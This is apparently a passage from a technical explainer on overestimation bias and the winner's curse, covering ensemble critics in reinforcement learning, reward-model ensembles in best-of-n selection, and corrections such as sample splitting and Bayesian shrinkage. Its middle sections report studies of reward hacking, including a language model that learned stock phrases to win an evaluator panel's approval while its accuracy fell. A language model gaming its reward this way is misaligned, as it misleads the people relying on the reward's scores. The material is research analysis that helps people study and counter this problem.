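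The experiment compared averaging 3 to 50 networks, taking the minimum of 2 to 10, and trimming 0 to 16 of 25 estimates, with 100 runs per setting. At its best settings, trimming had the smallest bias of the three methods, and its errors varied least from action to action. Settings with less bias and variance generally chose actions closer to the best one. On a real task, nobody knows the true values, so the best number to drop is harder to find.

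The main comparison used five simulated bodies that had to learn to move. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of returns over ten runs, in thousands, and the number of estimates dropped per critic.

| Task | Dropped per critic | TD3 | SAC | Truncated Quantile Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 3.31 ± 0.55 | 2.86 ± 0.58 | 3.71 ± 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 15.12 ± 0.59 | 12.41 ± 5.14 | 18.09 ± 0.34 |
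| Walker2d | 2 | 5.11 ± 0.52 | 5.76 ± 0.46 | 7.03 ± 0.62 |
| Ant | 2 | 5.68 ± 1.04 | 6.16 ± 0.93 | 8.01 ± 0.87 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 5.40 ± 0.36 | 7.76 ± 0.46 | 9.54 ± 1.18 |

The new method had the highest average on every task, and its lead was statistically significant on all but Hopper. But trimming can't explain the whole lead, because on HalfCheetah the best setting trimmed nothing and the method still beat TD3 by 20%. The method also used five large critics, while SAC used two smaller ones, and on Humanoid it took more than three times as long to train for the same number of steps.

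Kuznetsov and colleagues separated these effects by starting from SAC and adding the changes one at a time on Humanoid and Walker2d, with four runs per version. Larger networks alone made little consistent difference. Estimating a distribution instead of a single value improved results on both tasks, especially Humanoid. Replacing the minimum with trimming made the results on Walker2d more stable. Pooling the estimates before trimming worked best on Humanoid, but trimming each critic separately seemed better on Walker2d. Going from two critics to five then helped on both tasks.

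With five critics, dropping two or three estimates per critic worked best on these two tasks, and dropping none was clearly worse. A single critic did worse than any ensemble, but the gains levelled off at about three critics. One would expect this levelling off if the critics share much of their error, and they do learn from the same stored experience and targets.

They also counted how many of the dropped estimates came from each critic. For a typical action, one of the five critics accounted for 35% of the dropped estimates and another for only 9%. Over many states and actions, however, all five accounted for almost equal shares. Different critics overestimated in different states and actions, so removing any one critic would not have had the same effect.

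The researchers evaluated each task separately and found that the best number of estimates to drop was 0, 2 or 5, depending on the task. These results therefore give no evidence that one amount of trimming suits every task. Someone with a new task would have to try several settings, and the benchmark scores don't account for that search. The best setting can also differ between two simulations of the same kind of body. In a different physics simulator, with two critics instead of five, the best number to drop per critic was 2 for HalfCheetah, 3 for Ant and Humanoid, and 5 for Hopper and Walker2d.

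### Adjusting the trim from observed returns

Those figures come from *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues, 2021), in which the program adjusts the number of dropped estimates during training. The program compares its value estimates for recent actions with the rewards it collected over the next 500 steps plus its own estimate of the rewards after that. Every 50,000 steps, it drops one more estimate from the pool if the original estimates were too high on average, or one fewer if they were too low.

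The long comparison is important because it depends almost entirely on rewards the program actually received. With γ = 0.99, an estimate 500 steps ahead has a weight of less than 1%, while in a one-step comparison the program's own next estimate has a weight of 99%. In their tests, the one-step version failed to control the bias and performed much worse, while longer comparisons gave similar results to one another.

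With two critics, the adaptive method kept the average bias close to zero. It always did better than the average of the fixed settings, and about as well as the second-best one. To match one adaptive run, a user of the fixed method would have to try anywhere from two settings to more than six, depending on the task.

They used the same adjustment to set the number of estimators in Maxmin and the weight on the minimum in a method related to TD3. It worked well in most tasks. But it earned lower returns than some fixed settings with more bias on Walker2d with the weighted minimum and on a helicopter game with Maxmin, even though it brought the bias closer to zero. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that a large average bias doesn't necessarily harm performance, and that their method applies the same correction in every state. Even when the average is right, the program can overrate one action relative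 to another, and regret comes from these relative errors.

### Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation

Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, replace trimming with a penalty or bonus that the program learns. Each combined estimate is

average of the critics + κ × (average absolute difference between pairs of critics).

When the critics' estimates differ, a negative κ lowers the combined estimate and a positive κ raises it. The program learns one κ for the critics' targets and another for the estimate the actor maximises.

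For critics' scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the average difference between pairs is 4, so setting κ to −0.375 gives 3.5, the same as dropping the highest score. But like a penalty on the standard deviation, this rule lowers the estimate as much for an isolated low score as for an isolated high one.

To adjust κ, the program takes a batch of stored steps and compares the actor's estimate for each action with that action's learning target. If the targets are mostly lower than the estimates, it raises the κ used in the targets and lowers the actor's κ. If they are mostly higher, it does the reverse. The rule uses only the sign of each difference, so it works the same way whether values reach ten or ten thousand.

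Both sides of this comparison come from the critics, except for one observed reward in each target. If all the critics overrate the same states, both sides can be too high, and the rule does not check them against a long-run return. The one-step comparison performed poorly in the adaptive trimming method, which suggests that this could matter, although that method used a different adjustment.

Werge and colleagues prove that κ settles at a value that cancels the average bias, under assumptions that include extremely wide networks and independent errors. Werge and colleagues acknowledge that real networks trained on shared data don't fully meet these assumptions. The proof also requires κ to be close enough to zero for errors to shrink as they pass from one target to the next. By direct calculation, this means within about 0.009 of zero for ten critics and γ = 0.99. The experiments started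 the targets' κ at −0.8 and let it move anywhere between −1 and 1, so the proof does little to explain why the method worked.

The main experiments used ten critics on 14 control tasks, with ten runs each and 20 rounds of training per step. The closest competing method was REDQ, which uses the lower of two randomly chosen critics for each target and the plain average of all ten for the actor. Since the lower of two numbers is their average minus half their difference, REDQ's target, averaged over all possible pairs, is exactly the formula above with κ fixed at −0.5. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to testing whether learning the size of the correction helps.

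The adaptive method beat every other method in the comparison on ten of the 14 tasks. REDQ beat it on the other four by less than 5%. Many of the adaptive method's leads over REDQ were also small, such as 1% and 2% on the two tasks with a four-legged robot. Its largest lead was on a task in which a one-legged robot had to stand, where it scored 935 and REDQ scored 109. Those scores average only the middle half of the results. The averages of all the results were 779 and 318, and both methods varied widely from run to run.

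A version of SAC that used the minimum of all ten critics did far worse, scoring below 10 on six tasks, including Ant, where the adaptive method scored 4,744. With independent normal errors, the minimum of ten falls nearly three times as far below the mean, on average, as the minimum of two. This version also trained its actor on the minimum, so the low scores may not come from the targets alone. On one of the humanoid tasks it almost matched the adaptive method, which again shows how much the right amount of pessimism depends on the task.

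The κ for the critics' targets usually stayed negative, while the actor's was usually near zero or positive. Truncated Quantile Critics similarly trims the targets but uses an untrimmed average for the actor. Werge and colleagues did not test that method, so it is unclear whether their learned penalty would beat a well-chosen trim. With only two critics and one round of training per step, the adaptive method scored best on just two of the 14 tasks.

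## Reward-model ensembles when many answers are searched

A reinforcement learning program can discover that it has overrated an action by trying it, but a language model that has to return one answer usually gets no such correction. Developers often choose that answer with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The candidate answers are the options, several reward models can form the ensemble, and the search can cover thousands of answers.

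### Reward models and best-of-n selection

To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer they prefer. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If one answer scores one point higher than another, 73% of people should prefer it, rising to 88% for a two-point lead. The scores contain errors because the training data are limited and people often disagree about which answer is better.

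In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Here n is the number of options, K. As in any choice by the highest noisy score, the winner's score is too high on average. Researchers call it overoptimisation, or reward hacking, when a stronger search keeps raising the score but the answers stop improving or get worse.

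Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to give higher-scoring answers. This can push the answers further from the reward model's training data than picking the best of n does.

### Average, lowest score and spread penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard of quality and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. This let them compare the winning answer's score with its "true" value, but it required assuming that the large model was right.

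Their main ensemble had five models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three rules for combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus half the variance. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With up to 12,500 answers to each question, all three rules chose answers about 30% better than a single reward model did when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when a quarter of the labels were reversed. With reversed labels, however, the average's choices got worse beyond a certain number of answers, while the other two rules showed no such decline. This may be because the reversed labels gave individual models large errors that the others didn't share, which is when discarding high scores helps most.

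In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model did prevent it, without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty for moving away had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and quality fell.

Coste and colleagues argue that using the lowest score avoids choosing an overrated answer as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. But all five members started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have overrated some of the same answers.

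### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this common origin matters. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, and fine-tuning adapts it to a task. They pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles of five models from the same pretraining run with ensembles of five models from different runs.

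The experiments used preferences recorded from people and a larger reward model as the evaluator. They measured the win rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model. For summaries of Reddit posts, with 64 candidates and reward models of 3 billion parameters, a single reward model had a win rate of 85.3%. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised it to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%.

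The experiment also included the median and the lowest score, which, unlike the average, can be distorted by constant differences between members' scores. Adding 10 to a reward model's scores for every answer to a question does not change the preferences it predicts, so training leaves this constant undetermined. The constant shifts every answer's average equally and so does not affect the ranking. But if one of five members scored every answer 10 points higher than the others did, trimming would discard that member's score every time. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero.

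The table gives win rates, in percent, for ensembles with different pretraining. The small models have 220 million parameters and the large ones 3 billion. Each post had 64 candidate summaries, and each dialogue had 32 candidate replies.

| Rule | Summaries, small models | Summaries, large models | Dialogue, small models | Dialogue, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
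| Average | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| Lowest score | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |

The average did better than the median in every column and better than the lowest score in three of the four. This is roughly what one would expect if the errors have equal spread and few extreme values, since the median and the lowest score then only add noise. The two cautious rules did slightly better for small models choosing summaries, which Eisenstein and colleagues take as a sign that the members' scores varied more there. The differences between rules are small, and in most columns the choice of rule mattered less than whether an ensemble was used.

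The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second evaluator, a general language model not trained on those data, also ranked the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models on both tasks. In its rankings, different pretraining gave a significant further gain for summaries but not for dialogue.

### Errors that all members share

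The same study gives a rough measure of how much error the members share. When a large reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winners 2.88 on average. Other reward models with the same pretraining scored them 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as models with different pretraining, 0.25 points against 0.53.

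The excess grew about 3.5 times, from 0.15 points with two answers to 0.53 with 64. The average of the largest of n normal errors grows 4.2 times over the same range, so the pattern is close to the ordinary winner's curse. These figures must leave out some error, because models trained on the same preferences can all be wrong about the same answer.

Reinforcement learning exposed some of these shared errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the average of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the language model gave lists about half the time. Its summaries doubled in length on the Reddit task, while on a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, they got shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because every member rewarded them.

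Eisenstein and colleagues were more negative than Coste and colleagues, concluding that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They suggest that training moves the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models then give similar scores, so a rule based on disagreement does not detect the error.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

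Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this point in a preprint from August 2026. They measure disagreement on an answer as the average squared distance of its J scores from their mean. The answer's true value and the shared error are the same in all J scores, so both cancel. If each member's error has variance σ² and a fraction ρ of it is shared, average disagreement is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

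For an ensemble of five reward models whose errors each have standard deviation σ = 1, the expected variance of the scores around their mean is 0.8 when the errors are independent and 0.08 when each pair of errors has correlation ρ = 0.9. But the variance of the error in the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.92, so the ensemble whose members agree more closely is less accurate.

No other calculation on the scores can recover the missing information. Each score is the sum of true value, shared error and member-specific error. If the numbers h(k), one for each answer, average zero, then adding h(k) to the true value of answer k and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged, and the shared error still averages zero. The scores fit both sets of true values equally well.

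Suppose five judges all give answer A a score of about 8 and answer B about 6. These scores could be accurate, or all five judges could be overrating A by 2 and underrating B by 2, which would make B the better answer. Trimming, the median, the lowest score and a penalty on spread use only the scores, so they all pick A in both cases.

The proof leaves two options. We can assume some structure for the errors, or compare the scores with something outside the ensemble, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem. A single noisy reference is not enough, because its noise would be counted as shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors solve this problem. They measure the ensemble's errors against each reference separately and take the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels the references' noise. In a simulation where the true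 variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy reference and 0.623 with two.

Good references are hard to find for ordinary questions. The scores from two outside judges had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the judges tended to rank the answers in opposite directions.

### How search and shared error combine

Afrin and Shihab prove that average overstatement is at most √(2v log n) when n answers are searched. Here v is at least the variance of the combined score's error, and it also limits how heavy that error's tails can be. Error shared between ensemble members increases v, which raises the limit by more as n grows. With five members, σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and normal errors, v is 0.6, so the limit for 32 answers is 2.04.

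Going from 32 answers to 1,024 doubles log n, so v would have to halve from 0.6 to 0.3 to keep the limit the same. Adding reward models can only reduce v to 0.5, the part that they share, so at this level of correlation no number of extra models can make up for the longer search.

The limit also holds when later answers depend on earlier scores, but only if, given everything seen so far, the errors on each new answer still average zero and have equally light tails. A search that learns which kinds of answer the ensemble overrates will break that condition, so the theorem doesn't cover training in which the language model keeps adapting to the ensemble.

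In their tests on real models, adding judges again improved the value estimates more than the choices. With 32 answers per question, going from one judge to four reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. Regret fell only from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. They tested only one panel of four judges, so it's unclear whether the gains came from the number of judges or the quality of the ones added.

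In these tests, regret is also larger than overstatement, which cannot happen on average when every answer's error averages zero. The likely reason is a second winner's curse. The study used one outside judge's scores as the true values and counted the answer with the highest score as the best. That score was probably too high, which would inflate measured regret.

Their mathematics audit with five judges also tested two cautious rules, one using the lowest judge's score and the other penalising disagreement among the judges. On 120 test problems with 32 answers each, both rules picked a correct answer on 13 problems, and the plain average did so on 12. Neither rule was reliably better than the average. After the scores were centred, which removes any constant deduction, both rules overstated the winner's value by more than the average did. The language model that wrote the answers was very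 small, and only 3% of its attempts were correct, so larger models could give different results.

### When averaging many reward models works

A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, May 2026) appears to offer more hope. It applies to language models trained to earn a high reward while staying close to their original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results, where r is the reward and a smaller λ permits larger changes. If r is the average of J reward models, the theorem guarantees that the quality of the trained model's answers approaches what the true reward would give as J grows. The remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√J, so quadrupling J halves the bound on the gap.

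The theorem assumes that the reward models come from independent training runs and that, for every answer, their errors average to zero across such runs. This rules out shared error. If every run tends to overrate long answers, averaging more runs won't remove that bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show what can happen when the assumption fails. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct solutions. Four language models, including the one in training, read each answer and estimated the probability that the reply to "Is the answer correct?" was "Yes". The reward was the average of the four log probabilities.

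Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the panel's reward kept rising. The model had learned to write stock phrases that most of the panel accepted, such as a claim that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

Averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. One low probability could therefore have reduced the reward sharply, so the collapse suggests that too few evaluators still gave low probabilities.

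Giving the evaluator outside information worked better. With a single evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct solution in 10% of its prompts, and accuracy remained stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. This fits the proof that shared error can't be found from the scores alone, although they were training a model rather than picking the best of n fixed answers.

### When more answers make the choice worse

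Best-of-n selection doesn't always go wrong as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive the conditions from a curve Q(u), the average true value of answers whose score is at quantile u. The highest of n quantiles has density n·u^(n−1), so the winner's average true value is

∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1.1% of the score distribution half the time. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still choose badly if its highest scores are unreliable. The winner's average value can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that answers with higher scores are worse on average than answers with slightly lower ones.

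Whether a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer depends largely on the tails of the errors. Suppose half the answers are good (worth 1), half are bad (worth 0), and one answer has a high score s. If the errors are standard normal, a good answer is exp(s − 1/2) times as likely as a bad one to get that score, which is 12 times at s = 3 and 245 times at s = 6. If the errors have exponential tails of scale 1, the ratio stays at 2.7 however high the score is. If the density of the errors falls as the inverse cube of their size, the ratio is [s/(s − 1)]³, which falls from 1.4 at s = 10 to 1.03 at s = 100, so an extremely high score is almost no evidence that the answer is good.

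Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and don't depend on true value, searching more answers never lowers the winner's average value. If the errors instead have exponential tails, the winner's average value levels off, and with heavier tails it eventually returns to that of a random answer. If the errors vary most on bad answers, even normal errors can make the winner worse than a random answer.

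They then examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers scoring in the top eighth were at least as good as average. All six exceptions were in one test of code generation. On that test, one reward model did best with two answers, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. For three others, any search lowered accuracy, and picking the best of 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than taking a random answer. A pool of 32 can't show what would happen with thousands of answers, since a fault in the top 0.1% of scores would rarely affect the choice among 32.

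### Trimming reward-model scores

None of these studies tested one-sided trimming of reward-model scores, such as discarding the highest of five and averaging the other four. They tested the lowest score, the median and penalties on spread. Averaging all five scores discards none and taking the lowest discards four, so the tests cover both ends of the range but not the one-sided trims in between. A mild trim could do better than either.

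Discarding each answer's highest score might help when the reward models' errors vary most on bad answers. Suppose a language model writes five good answers worth 1 and five bad ones worth 0. Five reward models score each answer with independent normal errors that have standard deviation 0.5 on good answers and 2 on bad ones. By direct calculation, choosing the answer with the highest average score gives a bad answer 34% of the time. Discarding each answer's highest score before averaging lowers bad answers' scores by an average of 0.58 and good answers' scores by only 0.15, and the chance of choosing a bad answer falls to 16%.

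If the reward models share all their error instead, the chance is about 70% with or without trimming. Evidence of shared error in real ensembles suggests that the benefit would be much smaller than with independent errors. A test on a task such as code generation, where programs can be run to check them, would show how much of the benefit remains.

### Softer selection

A system can also leave the scores unchanged and rely less on the highest one. Soft best-of-n draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n selection. The exponential weight has the same form as in the ideal trained model, with β in place of 1/λ.

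Softer selection helps when the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scoring just below them. When errors are normally distributed and don't depend on true value, answers with higher scores are better on average, so softer selection only lowers quality.

Gui and colleagues compared a soft rule based on ranks with a simple cap on the number of answers. They used known correct answers to half of the questions to choose the cap, then tested it on the other half. In the six combinations with unreliable top scores, the cap raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 percentage points, and the soft rule raised it by almost exactly the same amount. Over all 65 combinations, the gains were below one point. Choosing a cap requires checked answers from the same task, but a developer can also learn from them which reward models need a cap.

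A robotics experiment gives similar evidence outside language. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot-control model propose up to 75 actions at a time in simulation, and scored them with a second simulator that had deliberate errors. Even when they discarded every action that this second simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe actions chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because the larger search found more actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

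With 75 candidates, the best soft setting raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of simulator error, from 47.8% to 52.2% for another and from 44.5% to 45.8% for a third. The best value of β differed each time, and Khattar and colleagues compared the settings on the same tasks they used to report the results. Each percentage comes from 600 runs, so a gain of four points is about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. Two of the soft results are higher than the 49.8% that ordinary selection achieved with an error-free simulator. Some of the gain may therefore be chance, or may come from faults in the scoring rule, which looks only five steps ahead.

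## Corrections that act on the selection itself

A good correction for the winner's curse lowers the winner's estimated value a lot when many options are close and very little when one is far ahead. Trimming can't do this, because the deduction from an option depends only on that option's own scores. Other methods can, either by valuing the winner with scores that weren't used to choose it or by calculating how much of a high score is likely to be error.

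### Choosing with some members and scoring with others

Suppose the chooser divides the J members into groups A and B. Group A's average scores decide the winner, w, and group B's average score for that option, s_B(w), becomes its estimated value. If the two groups' errors are independent, group A's choice gives no information about group B's error on the winner. That error still averages zero, so

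E[s_B(w) − v(w)] = 0.

This holds for any number of options and any true values, as long as group B's scores are unbiased. The chooser doesn't need to know how large the errors are. With ten equally good options and five independent members of standard deviation 1, the plain average overstates the winner's value by 0.69. Choosing with three members and scoring with the other two removes the entire overstatement.

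An estimate from two scores is noisier than one from five, though. Direct calculation gives a root-mean-square error in the winner's estimate of 0.71 after splitting and 0.74 for the plain average. A single estimate after splitting is therefore about as far from the truth as the plain average, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Splitting also makes the choice worse. If two options differ by 0.5, choosing with three members instead of five raises the chance of picking the worse one from 21% to 27%, and average regret from 0.11 to 0.14. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) measures this loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. Using half of the data to choose the best site and the other half to estimate its effect lowered the chosen site's average effect on earnings by $514,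 more than a quarter of the average effect when all the data were used to choose.

Splitting also doesn't remove error that the two groups share. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, the plain average of five members overstates the value of the winner among ten equal options by 1.19. Choosing with three members and scoring with two still overstates it by 0.94, because group B's scores contain some of the same error that led to group A's choice. Discarding each option's highest score leaves an overstatement of 0.99, so splitting is only slightly better than trimming here.

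Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data by swapping the groups' roles and averaging the two results. A chooser can also leave out one member at a time, choose with the rest, score that choice with the member left out, and average the scores over all members. This produces a deduction only when leaving out a member changes the winner, because otherwise the result is the winner's plain average.

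Suppose five members score one option 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, and all score a rival 4.5. The first option wins with an average of 5. The rival wins when the member who gave the 11 is left out, so that round contributes 4.5 instead of 11, and the leave-one-out estimate is 3.7. If the rival's scores were all 3, the first option would win every round and the estimate would stay at 5. Trimming the highest score would lower the first option's average by 1.5 in both cases.

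### Estimating the best available value

A chooser may want to know how good the best option is, even without being sure which one it is. For example, a firm may want to know whether any of its advertisements earns more than it costs to show. Splitting underestimates the best option's value on average. It correctly values the option that group A picks, but that option is sometimes not the best, so the average shortfall equals the regret from choosing with group A alone.

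In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) proves that this downward bias disappears only if there is no chance of picking an option worse than the best. Splitting is therefore unbiased when all options are equally good, the case in which the highest score overstates the most. For two options, he proves that the shortfall is at most half the standard deviation of the difference between the scores used to choose.

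Double Q-learning applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It keeps two sets of value estimates and uses one to pick the next action and the other to value it. This is why it tended to underestimate in the experiments with Maxmin Q-learning.

No estimator of the best available value is unbiased in general. Van Hasselt cites a 1968 proof for two normal distributions and a 1985 extension to more options and other distributions. With two options and normal errors, the average of any estimate changes smoothly as the true values change, but the larger of the two true values has a kink where they are equal. A smooth curve can't match a kinked one everywhere, so every estimator is biased for some true values. Splitting does give an unbiased estimate of the winner's own value, which is a different target because it depends on which option wins.

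The downward bias from splitting can be larger than the upward bias it replaces. Suppose two options are worth 0.5 and 0, and five independent members score them. By direct calculation, the higher of the two plain averages has an expected value of 0.58, and the leave-one-out estimate has an expected value of 0.38. As an estimate of the best value, 0.5, the leave-one-out estimate is therefore too low by 0.12, while the plain average is too high by 0.08. The leave-one-out estimate is nearly right for the winner, however, since the option with the higher average over all five scores is worth 0.39 on average.

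Van Hasselt found the same reversal in a test that fitted polynomials to noisy data. The highest score was 0.018 too high, and leave-one-out cross-validation, the equivalent of leaving out one member at a time, was 0.190 too low.

He also simulated click rates for advertisements. In one test, 1,000 advertisements shared 100,000 visitors and all had a true click rate of 50%. The highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high on average, while cross-validation was unbiased. In a more realistic test, 300,000 visitors saw advertisements with true rates spread between 2% and 5%. The highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate with 30 advertisements but the least accurate with 3,000. Choosing an advertisement from a single observation of each, then estimating its rate from its remaining observations, was by far the worst method with 30 advertisements and nearly the best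 with 3,000.

Standard five- or ten-fold cross-validation, which chooses with most of the data and scores with the rest, was never the most accurate method in these experiments. Van Hasselt suggests calculating both the highest score and a cross-validated estimate. If they are close, both are more likely to be accurate. If they are far apart, he advises against simply averaging them, because either one may have nearly all the bias.

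### Bayesian shrinkage

A chooser can use all the scores for both purposes by combining them with a prior, which describes how the options' true values are likely to be distributed before anyone scores them. Let s stand for all the scores together. The posterior mean of option k is

m(k) = E[v(k) | s],

the average true value of option k given those scores. The chooser picks the option w with the highest posterior mean and reports m(w) as its value.

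The proof that this removes the average overstatement takes two steps. Once the chooser has seen the scores, w is a particular option, so its expected true value is

E[v(w) | s] = m(w).

The expected overstatement is therefore zero for every set of scores, and so zero on average. This holds for any number of options and any rule that chooses by the scores alone. Picking the highest posterior mean also gives the lowest expected regret, because no other option has an expected true value higher than m(w).

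This doesn't contradict the optimizer's curse theorem, which keeps the true values fixed and averages over the errors. Smith and Winkler argue for averaging over the true values that could have produced the scores, because a person making a choice knows the scores but not the true values. They call the result "disciplined skepticism". The proof assumes that the prior and the description of the errors are right.

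If true values are normal with mean μ and variance τ², and the average score has a normal error with variance V, then

posterior mean = μ + [τ²/(τ² + V)] × (score − μ).

The formula shrinks each score towards the prior mean, μ. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and five independent members have errors of standard deviation 1. Then V is 0.2 and the weight on the score is 1/1.2, or five sixths. The correct deduction is 0.50 for a winner scoring 3 and 0.17 for a winner scoring 1. Discarding the highest of the five members' scores deducts 0.29 on average in both cases. Trimming also lowers scores below the prior mean, which should be raised.

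The right average deduction also grows with the number of options. By direct calculation, it is 0.10 for the winner of two options, 0.28 for ten, 0.46 for a hundred and 0.59 for a thousand. Discarding one score of five therefore happens to be about right on average with ten options and this prior. Shrinkage makes the right average deduction in all four cases without using the number of options, because having more options raises the winning score and a higher score gets a larger deduction.

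If all the options have the same prior and equally precise scores, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect regret. If some scores are less precise, shrinkage moves them further and can change the winner. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's method, gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels is 60, so choosing the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50.

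The errors on these labels have a standard deviation of about 8. If the chooser's prior for each box has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, the label of 60 shrinks to about 49, and the chooser picks the exact box. With a prior standard deviation of 8, the label shrinks only to about 52, and the chooser still picks the noisy box.

This pattern can also hold when the distributions are not normal. Vaeth (2025) proves that the posterior mean moves closer to the prior mean as scores become less precise for any symmetric, log-concave prior, provided the errors are symmetric and have a single peak. Log-concave priors include the normal distribution but exclude heavy-tailed distributions.

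### Where the prior comes from

The weak point of the Bayesian correction is its prior. Andrews and colleagues explain that Bayesian estimates remove the winner's curse on average over the prior, but can be too high or too low for particular true values. Suppose the chooser in the earlier example expects true values to vary with a standard deviation of 1, but all ten options are worth zero. Shrinking the winning score by a sixth then lowers the overstatement only from 0.69 to 0.57.

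The usual reply is a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior's mean and spread from the scores of all the options. Smith and Winkler used one in their original paper. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about their method, their model shrinks each score towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the scores. In the example of ten worthless options, the scores would vary about as much as they would from error alone, so a hierarchical model could shrink them much further.

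Empirical Bayes, a simpler version, estimates the spread of the true values by subtracting the error variance from the observed variance of the scores, then treats this estimate as known. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable with few options, and that shrinking towards the overall mean can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest. With two options, their formula sets the spread to zero whenever the scores differ by less than the standard error of the difference. If the options are equally good, this happens 68% of the time, and both get the same estimate.

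More options help only if the assumed shape of the prior is right. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing neighbourhoods in the 50 largest US commuting zones by how well children from poorer families did as adults. An empirical Bayes method with a normal prior reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. Its intervals contained the true value from 1% to more than 80% of the time, depending on the zone, and did worse on average where the normal distribution was a poorer fit.

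One response is to make the prior more flexible. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) propose a method for online experiments at Meta that is less sensitive to the choice of prior. The 2026 version gives each experiment's true effect a prior variance of λτ, where τ is common to all the experiments and λ varies between them and has its own prior. This makes the overall prior heavy-tailed, so the method shrinks a result far from the others proportionally less. That protects a truly exceptional result, but it also means a smaller correction for a result that is high because of a very large error.

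Shared error is harder to correct for. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, the error in the average of five scores has variance 0.6. The correct deduction for a winner scoring 3 is then 1.13, but a chooser who assumes independent errors still deducts 0.50.

Estimating everything from the scores makes this worse. The members' scores for each option have an average variance of only 0.5, which gives an estimated error variance of 0.1 for the average score. The average scores have a variance of 1.6 across options, so the calculation attributes the other 1.5 to differences in true value. The correction then deducts only 0.19 from a winning score of 3. For the winner of ten options, it reduces the average overstatement only from 0.73 to 0.61. Scores alone can't separate shared error from true value, so a hierarchical model needs outside evidence here, such as the results of earlier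 choices.

### Intervals for the winner's value

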